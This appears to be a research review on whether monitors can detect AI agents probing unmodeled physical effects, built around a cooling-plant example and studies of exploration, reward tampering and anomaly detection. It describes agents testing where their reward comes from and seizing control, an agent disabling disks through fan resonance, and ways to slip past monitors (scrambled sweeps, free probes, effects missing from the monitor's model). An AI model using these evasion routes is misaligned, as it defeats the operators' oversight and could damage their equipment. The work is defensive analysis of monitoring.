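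An AI agent gets up to 16 rounds of experiments in each world. In a typical world, it decides where to put test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and the simulator returns their paths with random noise. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its parameters to the data. At the end, it must explain the law in words and write code that predicts the paths of new particles. To pass, the agent must predict those paths with a squared error of less than a tenth of their variance, and its explanation must score at least nine out of ten from another language model, which marks it against criteria written by people.

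The researchers tested eleven models and gave each one five attempts per world. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4 per cent of the worlds in a single attempt and 50 per cent in at least one of five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 and 36.4 per cent. No open-source model passed more than 9.1 per cent, even with five attempts. The two leading models ran at their default reasoning settings, and newer models have since replaced them, so AI can now do at least this well.

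In a second version of the test, the simulator set the particles' starting conditions at random, and the agents could only analyse the results. The two leading models did worse than when they designed their own experiments. The open-source models did about equally well either way, which suggests that they gained little from designing experiments themselves.

Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation. In one run in the world with the alternating force, Claude Opus 4.7 detected that the particles' velocities were oscillating, requested measurements over longer times, and found the right law after four rounds. In another run, the same model concluded early that the force was steady. It then took measurements over shorter and shorter times, which were too brief to show the alternation, and confidently submitted the wrong law after five rounds.

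These results support the premise in one setting, where an agent meets a law that no earlier data reveal. The agent then has to experiment, and the better agents choose their experiments well. But the researchers designed the worlds to be unfamiliar, so the results don't show how often real unmodeled effects are like that. They also suggest that a warning could be brief, since four rounds were sometimes enough. And misusing an effect may require less understanding than passing the test. An agent trying to disable the disks would need only one accurate prediction about one fan speed, and GPT-5.5 predicted particle paths more accurately than any other model even though Claude Opus 4.7 explained the worlds better.

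### An argument that advanced agents would experiment

DiscoverPhysics tells its agents to experiment. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would experiment without being told to, to find out where its reward comes from. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

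They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to a reinforcement-learning agent as its reward. So far, the agent's rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent therefore can't tell from its data whether reward follows the box or the camera, and the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1.

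The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number between them. If its reward follows the paper, it has learned that controlling the camera's view is enough, however badly the world is going. Cohen and Hutter expect it then to seize as much energy and power as it can to protect the camera. Placing the paper is a clear example of a probe, but it might give little warning, because if the number on the paper is a 1, the agent starts to benefit from the trick during the test.

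Cohen, in *AI X-risk &gt;35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, discusses the six assumptions behind this conclusion. Four of them concern the experiment:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that reward comes from the physical mechanism that delivers it.
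- It can test that idea cheaply.

The other two assumptions are that an agent with enough options could probably take control of the reward, and that an advanced agent would beat people in a contest over it.

A simplified calculation shows why cost and planning horizon matter. Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to the camera hypothesis, would gain *g* in extra reward per step if it is true, plans over *T* steps, and pays *c* to run the test. It should run the test if

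*p* × *g* × *T* > *c*.

With *p* = 0.01, *g* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, an agent planning 10,000 steps ahead expects to gain 20 from the test and runs it, while one planning ten steps ahead expects to gain 0.02 and doesn't. Cohen likewise lists short planning horizons as a way to undermine the assumption that an agent gives up little by testing. An agent that has stopped learning gains nothing from the test.

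Cohen doubts that operators could block every test that would take an ordinary advanced agent little effort. Even in estimates deliberately tilted towards human survival, Cohen gives only a 30 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least 30 per cent of very advanced agents whose developers did nothing to avoid the problem, and a 3 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent of them. These numbers are Cohen's personal judgement and are not based on experiments.

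Some critics reject the starting point, arguing that an agent trained with rewards need not care about reward, and that people don't devote their lives to stimulating the reward signals in their own brains. Cohen replies that an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what earns points and then pursue it, which amounts to deliberately optimising reward. Cohen expects that an agent that found this worked would consider doing it elsewhere. Cohen also argues that people are a poor comparison because they have many innate drives that did not come from reward. The video-game example shows that a capable agent can investigate where reward comes from, but it is less convincing evidence that the agent would value reward above everything else outside such games.

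Another objection, from a commenter on Cohen's essay, is that an agent might think of the camera hypothesis, have an easy way to test it, and decline to do so in order to protect its present goals. Similarly, a monk may suspect that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse to try them, knowing that they would change what the monk cares about.

If Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are right, competent agents would naturally probe, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use probing as a signal. But their argument predicts that an agent will run a test only while its data can't distinguish between the hypotheses. If glare had once made the camera misread the box, and the reward had matched the misreading, the agent would already know that its reward depends on what the camera reads and would not need a test.

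### Circuits that nobody designed

Blind search finds physical effects without any hypotheses. In the best-known case, Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells in a corner of a reconfigurable chip. The algorithm repeatedly copies, mixes and randomly alters the best designs so far. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or external components. This was difficult because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

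A desktop computer loaded each design onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored its output. It tested 50 designs per generation for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials of five seconds each. The experiment took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project. None of the first 50 designs could do the task at all, but the final design appeared to do it perfectly.

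Thompson then traced the wires and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. Yet when Thompson locked certain unconnected cells to a constant value, the circuit performed worse. Those cells were probably influencing their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A verifier working from the wiring diagram would have proved, incorrectly, that they could not affect the output.

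An observer could have noticed something odd halfway through the experiment, when the output had waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. By the end, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts, though the circuit still depended on the unmodeled effect. Someone who checked only the finished circuit's inputs and outputs would have seen nothing unusual.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an evolutionary search that found an unwanted effect. The goal was to make a 25 kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits didn't oscillate stably but scored well by picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

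This result was partly due to the scoring method. Early random circuits almost never oscillate, so the experimenters rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. The scoring equipment sampled each circuit for 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. The circuits therefore seemed to be good oscillators until the experimenters examined them with an oscilloscope.

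Some of the successful oscillators also depended on their surroundings. A few stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground, and failed when Layzell disconnected it. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain how the oscillators worked, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate.

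The speed of these trials matters for monitoring. Loading a circuit took less than 1 millisecond, letting it settle took 5, and sampling took 2. Without other delays, about 7,500 trials would fit in the minute between two entries in the cooling plant's log.

Neither experiment is a case of physical exploitation, because neither involved a safety proof, but both show that a system can come to rely on unmodeled physics without forming a hypothesis or choosing a test. The search algorithm ran all the trials, and the result was built into the finished circuit. If people trained a cooling controller this way, it could already tend towards the resonant speed when it was installed at the plant. It would not need to run any experiments there, so the 2023 expectation that verified AIs would avoid risky experiments would not help.

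Blind search has two limits. First, it needs a score that rewards partial progress. Thompson reports that earlier attempts failed when the score registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a digital 1. Second, it needs contact with the real effect. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't produce a truly new kind of sensor, because the experimenter decides in advance which interactions it includes. Similarly, a controller trained only in a simulation with no vibration can't learn to use the disk resonance, although it may learn to exploit errors in the simulation. Operators could therefore prevent blind search from finding real effects by keeping training off the real plant, or watch for this by also running the monitor during training.

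### Rowhammer

People discovered Rowhammer, a memory-chip attack in which repeated reads flip nearby bits, through deliberate measurement. Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues published the first broad study of it in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014). They tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and caused errors in 110 of them. In the most vulnerable modules, about 139,000 accesses to one row of cells could cause an error if they all fell within the 64 milliseconds between routine memory refreshes.

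In the digital model of the chip, each of those reads is legal and returns the correct value, so a mismatch monitor would detect nothing until something read one of the damaged neighbours. But a monitor that counted reads could detect that a program had read the same few rows more than 100,000 times in a fraction of a second. Rowhammer therefore gives some support to the idea of watching for probing, because the experiment leaves a clear trace even at the coarse level, as long as somebody records how often each row is read.

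An AI today can read about Rowhammer instead of having to discover it, but it usually can't look up which bits will flip in a particular machine. The weak cells differ from chip to chip, so an attacker normally has to scan the memory for useful ones first. Similarly, any AI that has read about vibration can guess that some fan speeds may cause resonance that harms disks, but the exact speed depends on the individual rack. A monitor that watches for probing is therefore most likely to work against exploits that depend on the details of one machine, provided the AI can't already read those details somewhere.

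## How can information gathering be defined and measured?

A monitor for probing needs a measure of how much the agent could learn from an action and an estimate of how much learning the task requires. Without both, it can't distinguish a fan sweep from a speed change that only cools the room.

### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a result *Y* can take several values *y* with probabilities *p*(*y*), its entropy in bits is

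H(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Write *H*, in italics, for the hypothesis the agent is unsure about. The expected information gain of an action with result *Y* is

I(*H*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *H*).

The last term is the average uncertainty about the result that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. It is pure noise, so the formula subtracts it.

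Suppose the cooling plant's AI gives probability 0.1 to a resonance somewhere in the usable range of fan speeds. If there is one, a sweep raises the disk error count with probability 0.8. If there isn't, the count still rises with probability 0.05, because disks make errors for other reasons. The overall chance of a rise is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, which has an entropy of 0.544 bits. If the AI knew whether the resonance existed, the average remaining entropy would be 0.1 × 0.722 + 0.9 × 0.286 = 0.330 bits. The difference, about 0.21 bits, is how much the AI can expect the sweep to tell it about whether the resonance exists.

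*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent form that starts from the hypothesis instead of the result. The AI begins with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the resonance. If the errors increase, the probability it assigns to the resonance rises to 0.64, and if they don't, it falls to about 0.02. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.255 bits, which is again a reduction of 0.21 bits.

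In this calculation, the AI's uncertainty increases to 0.94 bits when the errors rise, because the odds are then closer to even. A monitor that checked whether the AI had become more certain after each action would therefore count the most revealing outcome of the sweep as a loss of information.

The figure of 0.21 bits also depends on the agent's prior beliefs. An AI that has already read the results of the technicians' sweep learns almost nothing by repeating the sweep. A monitor usually can't read the agent's beliefs, so its designers have to use their own model of them.

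A measure of information gathering also has to score sequences of commands, not just single ones. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011) studied simulated agents that learned how their actions moved them around mazes and other small worlds. An agent in a maze can only learn about the room it is in, so it may have to cross several familiar rooms to reach an informative one. The steps through familiar rooms are part of the probe even though they reveal nothing themselves.

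### What the information is worth

Bits measure how much an agent would learn, even if it has no use for the knowledge. The value of information measures how useful the knowledge would be for the agent's decisions. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) defines it as the expected return from the best decision made with the information minus the expected return from the best decision made without it.

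Suppose that in *T* days the operators will replace the plant's disks with solid-state drives, which vibration doesn't harm. Until then, running the fans at 60 per cent of full speed would save 1 unit of money a day. But if the resonance exists and lies at that speed, the first day of running them that way ruins disks worth 200 units, and the operators go back to the old speed. A sweep costs 2 units in power and slower disks, and its results have the probabilities given above.

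Switching to 60 per cent without a test has an expected return of 0.9*T* − 20. If the AI sweeps first and switches only when the errors don't rise, the expected return is 0.855*T* − 6, where 0.855 is the chance that there is no resonance and the sweep gives no false alarm. The 6 is the 2 units for the sweep plus an expected loss of 4 from the 2 per cent chance of missing a real resonance and losing 200.

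| Plan | Expected return with 5 days left | Expected return with 30 days left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old fan speed | 0 | 0 |
| Switch without a test | −15.5 | 7 |
| Sweep first, then decide | −1.7 | 19.7 |

The sweep yields 0.21 bits of information whether the AI has thirty days left or five. With thirty days left, that information is worth about 14.7 units before subtracting the units spent on the sweep, and the AI does best to run it. With five days left, the information is worth less than 0.3 units, and the AI should leave the fans alone.

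This AI accepts a short-term loss because its plan accounts for what it will know later, not because anyone gave it a separate incentive to experiment. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this Bayes-adaptive planning. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the planner treats its own beliefs as part of the state of the world. For each action, it considers the possible results, how each would change its beliefs, and what it would do next. Reducing uncertainty is valuable in such a plan only for the extra reward it may bring. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes that optimal exploration does not try to reduce irrelevant uncertainty.

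The exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible. In an example from Amin and colleagues with two states, two actions and unknown transition probabilities, the number of belief states quadruples with every step the planner looks ahead, passing a million at ten steps. Practical agents therefore approximate it, as would a monitor that tried to work out how much probing a job justifies.

### Steering and probing at once

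Control engineers met the same problem decades earlier. The engineer Feldbaum observed that the controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process towards its goal and disturb it enough to learn how it responds. Feldbaum called this dual control (recounted in Corva, 2026, *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*).

*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses about the simplest case possible, a single quantity that responds to a single input by an unknown amount. For the plant, let *x* be how many degrees the air is above its target, *u* the increase in fan speed, and *b* the unknown cooling per unit of speed. Then

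next *x* = *x* − *b* *u* + noise.

Suppose the controller's estimate of *b* has mean *μ* and variance *σ*². A naive controller treats *μ* as the truth and chooses *u* = *x*/*μ*. A cautious controller minimises the expected squared error at the next step, which gives

*u* = *μx* / (*μ*² + *σ*²).

With *x* = 4 and *μ* = 1, the naive controller raises the fans by 4 units. The cautious one raises them by 2 if *σ*² is 1, and by only 0.4 if *σ*² is 9. Greater uncertainty makes the cautious controller move the fans less, which gives it less information to learn from. In the extreme, it stops learning. A controller that plans further ahead avoids this by moving the fans more than the next step alone would justify.

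In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an explicit solution for a class of linear systems with one input, under worst-case disturbances. Rantzer notes that the input's effect is the central unknown in such problems because nobody can study it without using the input. This supports the premise that learning requires probes, though the probes need not be the agent's own.

Some designs separate information gathering from control. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes methods that first apply a probing input and then design a controller from the data. A monitor could recognise the probing phase from a schedule. Other designs probe the system while controlling it, for example by sending a fan command that is slightly larger than necessary.

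### When the model leaves the effect out

If the monitor's model gives the resonance zero probability, the same calculation for the sweep gives an expected information gain of exactly zero. Under this model, the chance of a rise in disk errors is 0.05, and knowing the truth about the resonance would not change it, so both entropies are 0.286 bits. The model still allows for a surprising error count, but only as noise.

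A monitor for probing that took its hypotheses from the world model would give zero scores to the experiments it is meant to catch. The agent's model might include the resonance, but the monitor would have no record of it.

More data can't raise a prior probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates this with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless. All five tests come back positive. The results favour the careless kitchen by more than three million to one, but the most likely explanation is that the test strips were contaminated, a hypothesis the inspector had not included.

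Even a model that includes the right quantity can fail to show which actions gather more information. Corva discusses a standard type of model in which actions shift a quantity by known amounts and the sensor's error is always the same size. An action then changes the average prediction but not its spread, so every action has the same expected information gain. In Corva's small example, staying put and moving two units away are equally informative. If the sensor instead becomes less accurate with distance, staying yields 0.79 bits and moving yields 0.24. A plant model with fixed thermometer error would likewise give a full sweep and a steady fan speed the same expected information gain about air temperature.

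### Allowing for something nobody has thought of

Wenmackers and Romeijn's remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis with a probability above zero. They don't specify that probability or exactly what the catch-all predicts. The inspector can still compare the clean and careless kitchens, because the unknown numbers cancel. When somebody proposes contaminated strips, the inspector can separate that hypothesis from the catch-all and count the earlier tests in its favour. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this scheme can lose the usual guarantee that beliefs eventually settle on the true hypothesis, and offers a repaired version.

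A monitor needs more than comparisons, however. Expected information gain depends on what the catch-all predicts, so the designers have to make up the missing numbers. Suppose they give a probability of 0.01 to "some unknown effect links the fans to the disks". If they assume such an effect would make a rise in errors 80 per cent likely, the sweep scores 0.027 bits. At 50 per cent, it scores 0.012. If they assume the effect would leave the chance of a rise at its usual 5 per cent, it scores zero again. The physics gives no reason to prefer any of these assumptions, and all the scores are far below the 0.21 bits that the AI can expect to gain from the sweep.

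Making the catch-all as broad as possible doesn't make it work. Abdulsamad and colleagues look for experiments that stay informative even if the model is wrong, by assuming the worst possible departure from it. If any departure is allowed, the worst one makes the results independent of the hypotheses, so the guaranteed gain of every experiment is zero. The method works only if someone first limits how wrong the model can be. *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) recommends calculating the gain from real measurements where possible, since a wrong model can make the expected gain very different from the actual one. That would correct a poor estimate of how the disks respond, but it can't add a missing hypothesis.

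A narrower catch-all would be better. For each control, such as fan speed, the designers could list the sensors that the task has no reason to combine with it, such as disk error counts, and assign some probability to an unknown link between each pair. They could do this without knowing about resonance, but an effect that shows up on an unlisted sensor would still score zero.

Quiggin's paper gives a reason besides monitoring to spend effort on such lists. It distinguishes the value of learning which possibility is true from the value of becoming aware that a possibility exists. In a simple model with two equally likely states, the two values add up to a constant total. Awareness alone captures the whole benefit if preparing for one state takes nothing away from preparing for the other, but it is worth nothing until information follows if all preparation for one state comes at the expense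 of the other. So if rubber mounts for the disks are cheap, the operators get most of the possible benefit as soon as somebody mentions vibration, even if nobody ever sweeps the fans.

### Looking for cost that nothing explains

The other way round the zero is to ignore hypotheses about physics and look at what the agent gives up. Let *V*\* be the best return the task allows according to the world model, and *V*(*a*) the expected return of what the agent actually did. The unexplained cost is

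*V*\* − *V*(*a*).

If an AI keeps using extra power in this way, it may be gaining something the model doesn't contain. The sweep in the example uses 2 units, and nothing in the world model justifies using them. The monitor can detect this without knowing what the AI is trying to learn. The weakness is that poor controllers also waste power, and so do good ones that are correcting for errors in the model.

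The measure also misses any probe that doesn't make the AI do its task worse. On a day when the heat from the servers varies widely, the fans may have to run through most of their range of speeds just to keep the servers cool. An AI that reads the disk error counts as the speeds change has carried out the sweep without doing its task any worse.

We should expect a capable agent to use free probes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) summarises Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. An agent with any possible use for the disk counts therefore has a reason to read them, and no reason to spend resources on a sweep if it can wait for a hot afternoon. But the theorem assumes that the agent's choices don't affect which state of the world it is in. Reading the counts is no longer free if doing so may set off an alarm, so a monitor that logs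 which sensors the AI consults could make some of these probes risky for it.

### Novelty is not evidence

Designers might try to avoid these difficulties with a simpler measure, such as how unusual an action or its result is. Reinforcement-learning researchers use many such measures as bonus rewards to make agents explore. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) tests several by working out exactly which behaviour would earn the most reward in a small imaginary environment.

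The environment is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses one of two modes, inspection or play, and cannot switch later. In inspection, the agent learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours that respond to the agent's buttons by a rule it already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. Play teaches the agent nothing about the machine, but inspection tells it something it might never learn by waiting, because an alarm that has been silent for a year could still ring tomorrow.

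Three common measures favour play:

- A count bonus pays more for observations that the agent has seen less often. The changing display keeps earning it, and in any run of at least 64 steps, every best-scoring strategy skips inspection.
- A prediction reward pays for observations that were hard to predict. Fair random digits stay hard to predict however long the agent watches, so play wins again.
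- Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it will observe. The buttons control the digits in play mode, and the dark display offers no such control.

Over any finite period, expected information gain is higher for inspection than for play. But Viteri and colleagues find that the two tie at two bits each if the agent adds up its gains forever without discounting later ones, because long silence makes a future alarm less and less likely. Measures that reward the total distance beliefs move can go wrong in another way. Two of them gave a higher score to learning three facts one after another than to learning the same three and a fourth all at once.

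They also prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and each has a prior probability above zero, a strategy that explores strictly better always has a higher total information gain. A monitor whose model omits the resonance assigns zero prior probability to worlds that contain it, so the guarantee does not hold when an agent probes for the resonance, which is the behavior the monitor is meant to detect.

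Viteri and colleagues were studying rewards for agents, but a monitor that used the same formulas would make the same mistakes. An AI that varied the fan speeds at random, with no access to the disk counts, would score highly on novelty but learn nothing about the disks. An AI could also learn the bad fan speed by opening one old maintenance report, which would score low on novelty.

### Greedy agents that explore

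Exploration is easier to detect in agents that have a separate mode for it. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) built game-playing agents that switch between an explore mode and an exploit mode, sometimes for long stretches within one game. The operators of such an agent could log every switch. But agents without an explore mode can also explore, so logging switches wouldn't detect all exploration.

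Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents only to maximise reward, with no bonus for curiosity or novelty. In the first task, an agent chose repeatedly among three slot machines with unknown odds, which stayed fixed for an average of 30 rounds and then changed. The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to predict the value of each choice from recent choices and rewards. Its training data came from random play, and in tests it always took the choice with the highest predicted value.

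On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the greedy agent scored 0.70, while Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, scored 0.61. The greedy agent's choices varied at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. In a second task, it had to cross a grid with hidden holes to reach a goal. It wandered widely in early attempts and later kept to paths that led to the goal, though in some trials it kept walking into walls or never found the goal.

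Rentschler and Roberts then removed the conditions they thought responsible, one at a time.

| What they changed | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| A new world after every round, on average | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Very short memory (32 tokens for the machines, 64 for the grid) | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit for reward in later rounds | little change | 0.41 |

Performance collapsed without a recurring world or enough memory. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that both are necessary for exploration to emerge. The scores alone can't show this, because an agent that explored but could not use what it found would also score badly. The shift from varied to settled behaviour is more direct evidence of exploration.

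Surprisingly, the agent in the last row still explored the slot machines, even though it got no credit for later rounds and so had no incentive to learn for the future. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the model's value estimates vary in a way that resembles random sampling from its beliefs, but they have no proof. Cohen suggested shortening an agent's planning horizon to discourage it from testing where its reward comes from. If Rentschler and Roberts are right, this would not reliably stop the agent from probing.

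A cooling plant has both conditions that mattered, since the building is the same every day and the controller has its logs. An AI trained there only to save power could well learn to test unusual fan speeds, with no bad intent and no explore mode to log. Neither probing nor high information gain would then be a sign of bad intent.

Information gathering is also unexplained if the AI gives up more to get the information than the information is worth to its task. In the worked example, a sweep with thirty days left easily passes this test. With five days left, the AI would be giving up 2 units for information worth less than 0.3 to its task, and the operators would have good reason to ask why. But this comparison works only if the monitor's model includes the possibility of a resonance, and it would miss a hostile AI that swept the fans when an honest one would.

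## How could a monitor detect probing from an agent's behaviour?

A monitor must decide from an agent's commands and sensor readings whether to raise an alarm. No published detector appears to target an AI that probes unmodeled physics, but researchers have built detectors for disturbances to robots, disloyal members of a robot swarm, and people who copy machine-learning models. Their work suggests four designs, which compare the agent's behaviour with a forecast of the world, a planner that does only the assigned task, a set of labelled purposes, or a list of possible goals.

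### Comparing the world with a forecast

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, built a mismatch monitor from DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a world model and practises inside it. Engineers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running while the agent worked. At each step it forecast the next 16 observations. Once those steps had passed, the monitor calculated the average error,

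*e* = (1/16) Σ |forecast − observation|, summed over the 16 steps,

and did the same for the reward. The researchers then disturbed the agent in the middle of its task.

| Task | Disturbance | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated figure walking | Gravity increases by 50 per cent | Rises each time the figure falls |
| Simulated arm holding up a ball | Gear ratio of the elbow triples | Rises from about 0.4 to 1.0 |
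| Simulated lunar lander, controlled from images | A push up and to the right | An error map shows where the lander left its predicted path |
| Simulated quadcopter flying round a square | A sudden force | Rises from below 0.25 to above 0.5, then returns to normal |
| Real 600-gram quadcopter, same task | A blow from a broomstick | A clear peak, then a return to its earlier level |

Domberg and Schildbach suggest triggering an emergency stop when the error passes a threshold, but they did not test a stop or report a false-alarm rate. The threshold could be hard to choose. The robot arm's error peaked at about 1.5 while it was picking up the ball normally, but only reached 1.0 when its elbow later became faulty. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the arm during normal work. Other disturbances disappeared in the average but often showed up in individual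 variables, so the researchers suggest monitoring variables separately or in small groups.

In the cooling plant, such a monitor could detect the result of a sweep only if the designers added disk error counts to the model. A mismatch would then appear when the fans reached the resonant speed, but by then the AI would have its answer too. A sweep that found no resonance would cause no mismatch.

DreamerV3 also forecasts the agent's future actions, using the same policy (the rule for choosing actions) that controls the agent. If training had given the agent a habit of testing fan speeds, the forecast would include those tests.

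### Comparing the agent with a planner that does only the task

To detect the sweep itself, a monitor can compare the agent's commands with those of a reference planner, a program that pursues only the assigned task. The monitor takes the current state *x* of the plant and the agent's action *a*, asks how probable that action would be under the reference planner, and calculates the score

−ln *p*(*a* | *x*).

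The less probable the action, the higher the score. One way to get the probabilities is from costs, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does in its model of how agents plan:

*p*(*a* | *x*) ∝ exp(−*β* *c*(*a*)).

Here *c*(*a*) is the cost of the best plan that starts with *a*, and *β* sets how strictly the planner avoids waste. If *β* is 2, an action that costs 2 units more than the best one is about 55 times less probable. The score therefore grows with any cost that the task does not justify. Like the measure of unexplained cost, it misses a probe that adds no cost, such as reading the disk error counts. To catch such a probe, the designers would have to treat reading a sensor as an action and give a low probability to reading sensors the task doesn't need.

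Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025), in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, tested a similar method on a robot swarm. The robots spread out to watch an area, and each moves towards the middle of the part that is closer to it than to any other robot. A disloyal robot can keep the others away from a spot by heading there itself, because they move off to even out the coverage. The researchers trained a neural network on 350 simulated runs of swarms without disloyal robots to estimate how probable each movement was, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. Their best detector averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over each robot's run and flagged any robot whose average was too low.

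They tested it on five disloyal strategies. One robot drove straight to its target, another behaved honestly at first and then moved towards the target in small steps, and a third broadcast false positions until it arrived. In 1,000 simulated runs per strategy, the detector caught at least 80 per cent of each type and flagged fewer than 5 per cent of honest robots. It did slightly worse with real robots. The network was trained without any examples of disloyal robots, which is encouraging because the designers of a probing monitor won't know exactly what a probe will look like.

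Detection failed for one robot because it happened to start in a good position and could keep control of its target with nearly normal movements. Another robot set off the alarm early, then made enough ordinary movements to bring its average back up, which cancelled the alarm. A plant's monitor could avoid the second failure by keeping an alarm active until a person clears it.

Wenger and colleagues could simulate honest robots because they knew the rule that honest robots follow. The plant's designers would need a reference planner that cools the building about as well as the AI does. If the AI is much better than the planner, its best ideas, which are the reason for using it, will look improbable.

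Other methods learn what is normal from records. *OIL-AD* (2024) describes a detector that needs only the past decisions of normal agents, without knowing their rewards or how their environment works. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) infers a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour, then flags new actions that earn unusually little of it. Neither method needs a hand-built planner. But if the AI was already probing when the operators made the records, the detector would learn that probing is normal.

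An improbable action, like unexplained cost, can have an innocent cause, such as a failing fan motor. The monitor therefore needs some evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

### Labelling what an action is for

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner*, trained a neural network to label the purpose of each action taken by an agent playing *Super Mario Bros*. Nobody labelled the training examples by hand. For each action, a program calculated the gain,

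*G* = *w* × (*v*(after) − *v*(before)) + (1 − *w*) × reward,

where *v* is the agent's estimate of how promising a situation is and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The program also measured how much the picture on the screen changed. It compared both numbers with averages from recent play and chose one of four labels.

| | Large change on screen | Small change on screen |
|---|---|---|
| **High gain** | Breakout | Self-improvement |
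| **Low gain** | Prospect | Hovering |

The network, called the Reasoner, then learned to predict the label from the difference between two successive frames.

"Prospect" is supposed to cover exploration and preparation for later rewards, but the calculation doesn't measure what the agent learned. In the cooling plant, a fan sweep would probably be classed as "prospect" because it changes a lot and gains little, but so would a serious mistake. Reading the disk error counts would be classed as "hovering" because it changes nothing and gains nothing.

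Guo and colleagues made a trained agent's choices more random to test how the labels responded to exploration. The share of "breakout" actions fell and the share of "hovering" rose, but "prospect" showed no clear trend. Pressing buttons at random differs from experimenting with a purpose, so this wasn't a direct test of whether the network can detect probes. But the result does make "prospect" poor evidence of exploration, even though it has the most relevant name of the labels.

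More recent detectors can examine activity inside the agent's neural network. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes one for groups of AI agents. The detector averages the network's internal activations during harmless runs, then raises an alarm when an agent's activations differ from that average by more than a set amount. This could reveal a change that the agent's commands don't show, but the alarm indicates only that the activations are unusual, not what the agent is trying to do. An agent that writes out its reasoning may state its purpose there, if the reasoning can be trusted.

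There is better evidence that people can recognise information gathering. In *Learning or doing?*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024) filmed volunteers shaking boxes. Some tried to work out the number, size or shape of the objects inside, while others tried to shuffle the objects or make them collide or jump. A hundred observers watched the 216 videos and could tell who was trying to learn something and who was trying to do something, even when the experimenters hadn't told them which actions to expect. In a follow-up experiment in *Learning looks different from doing*, observers who misidentified an action tended to confuse one kind of learning with another, or one kind of doing with another.

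People's movements can reveal the purpose of their actions, at least when they have no reason to hide it. A plant's designers could try to train a classifier to distinguish the technicians' resonance sweeps from ordinary fan schedules. It might well detect another sweep that went through the speeds in order, but an AI that tested the same speeds in a scrambled order over several days would be much harder to catch.

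### Inferring the agent's goal

A sequence of actions is usually better evidence of an agent's purpose than any single action. Goal recognition uses a model of what the agent can do and a list of goals it might have to find the goal that best explains a record of its actions. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) cites a description of this as planning in reverse.

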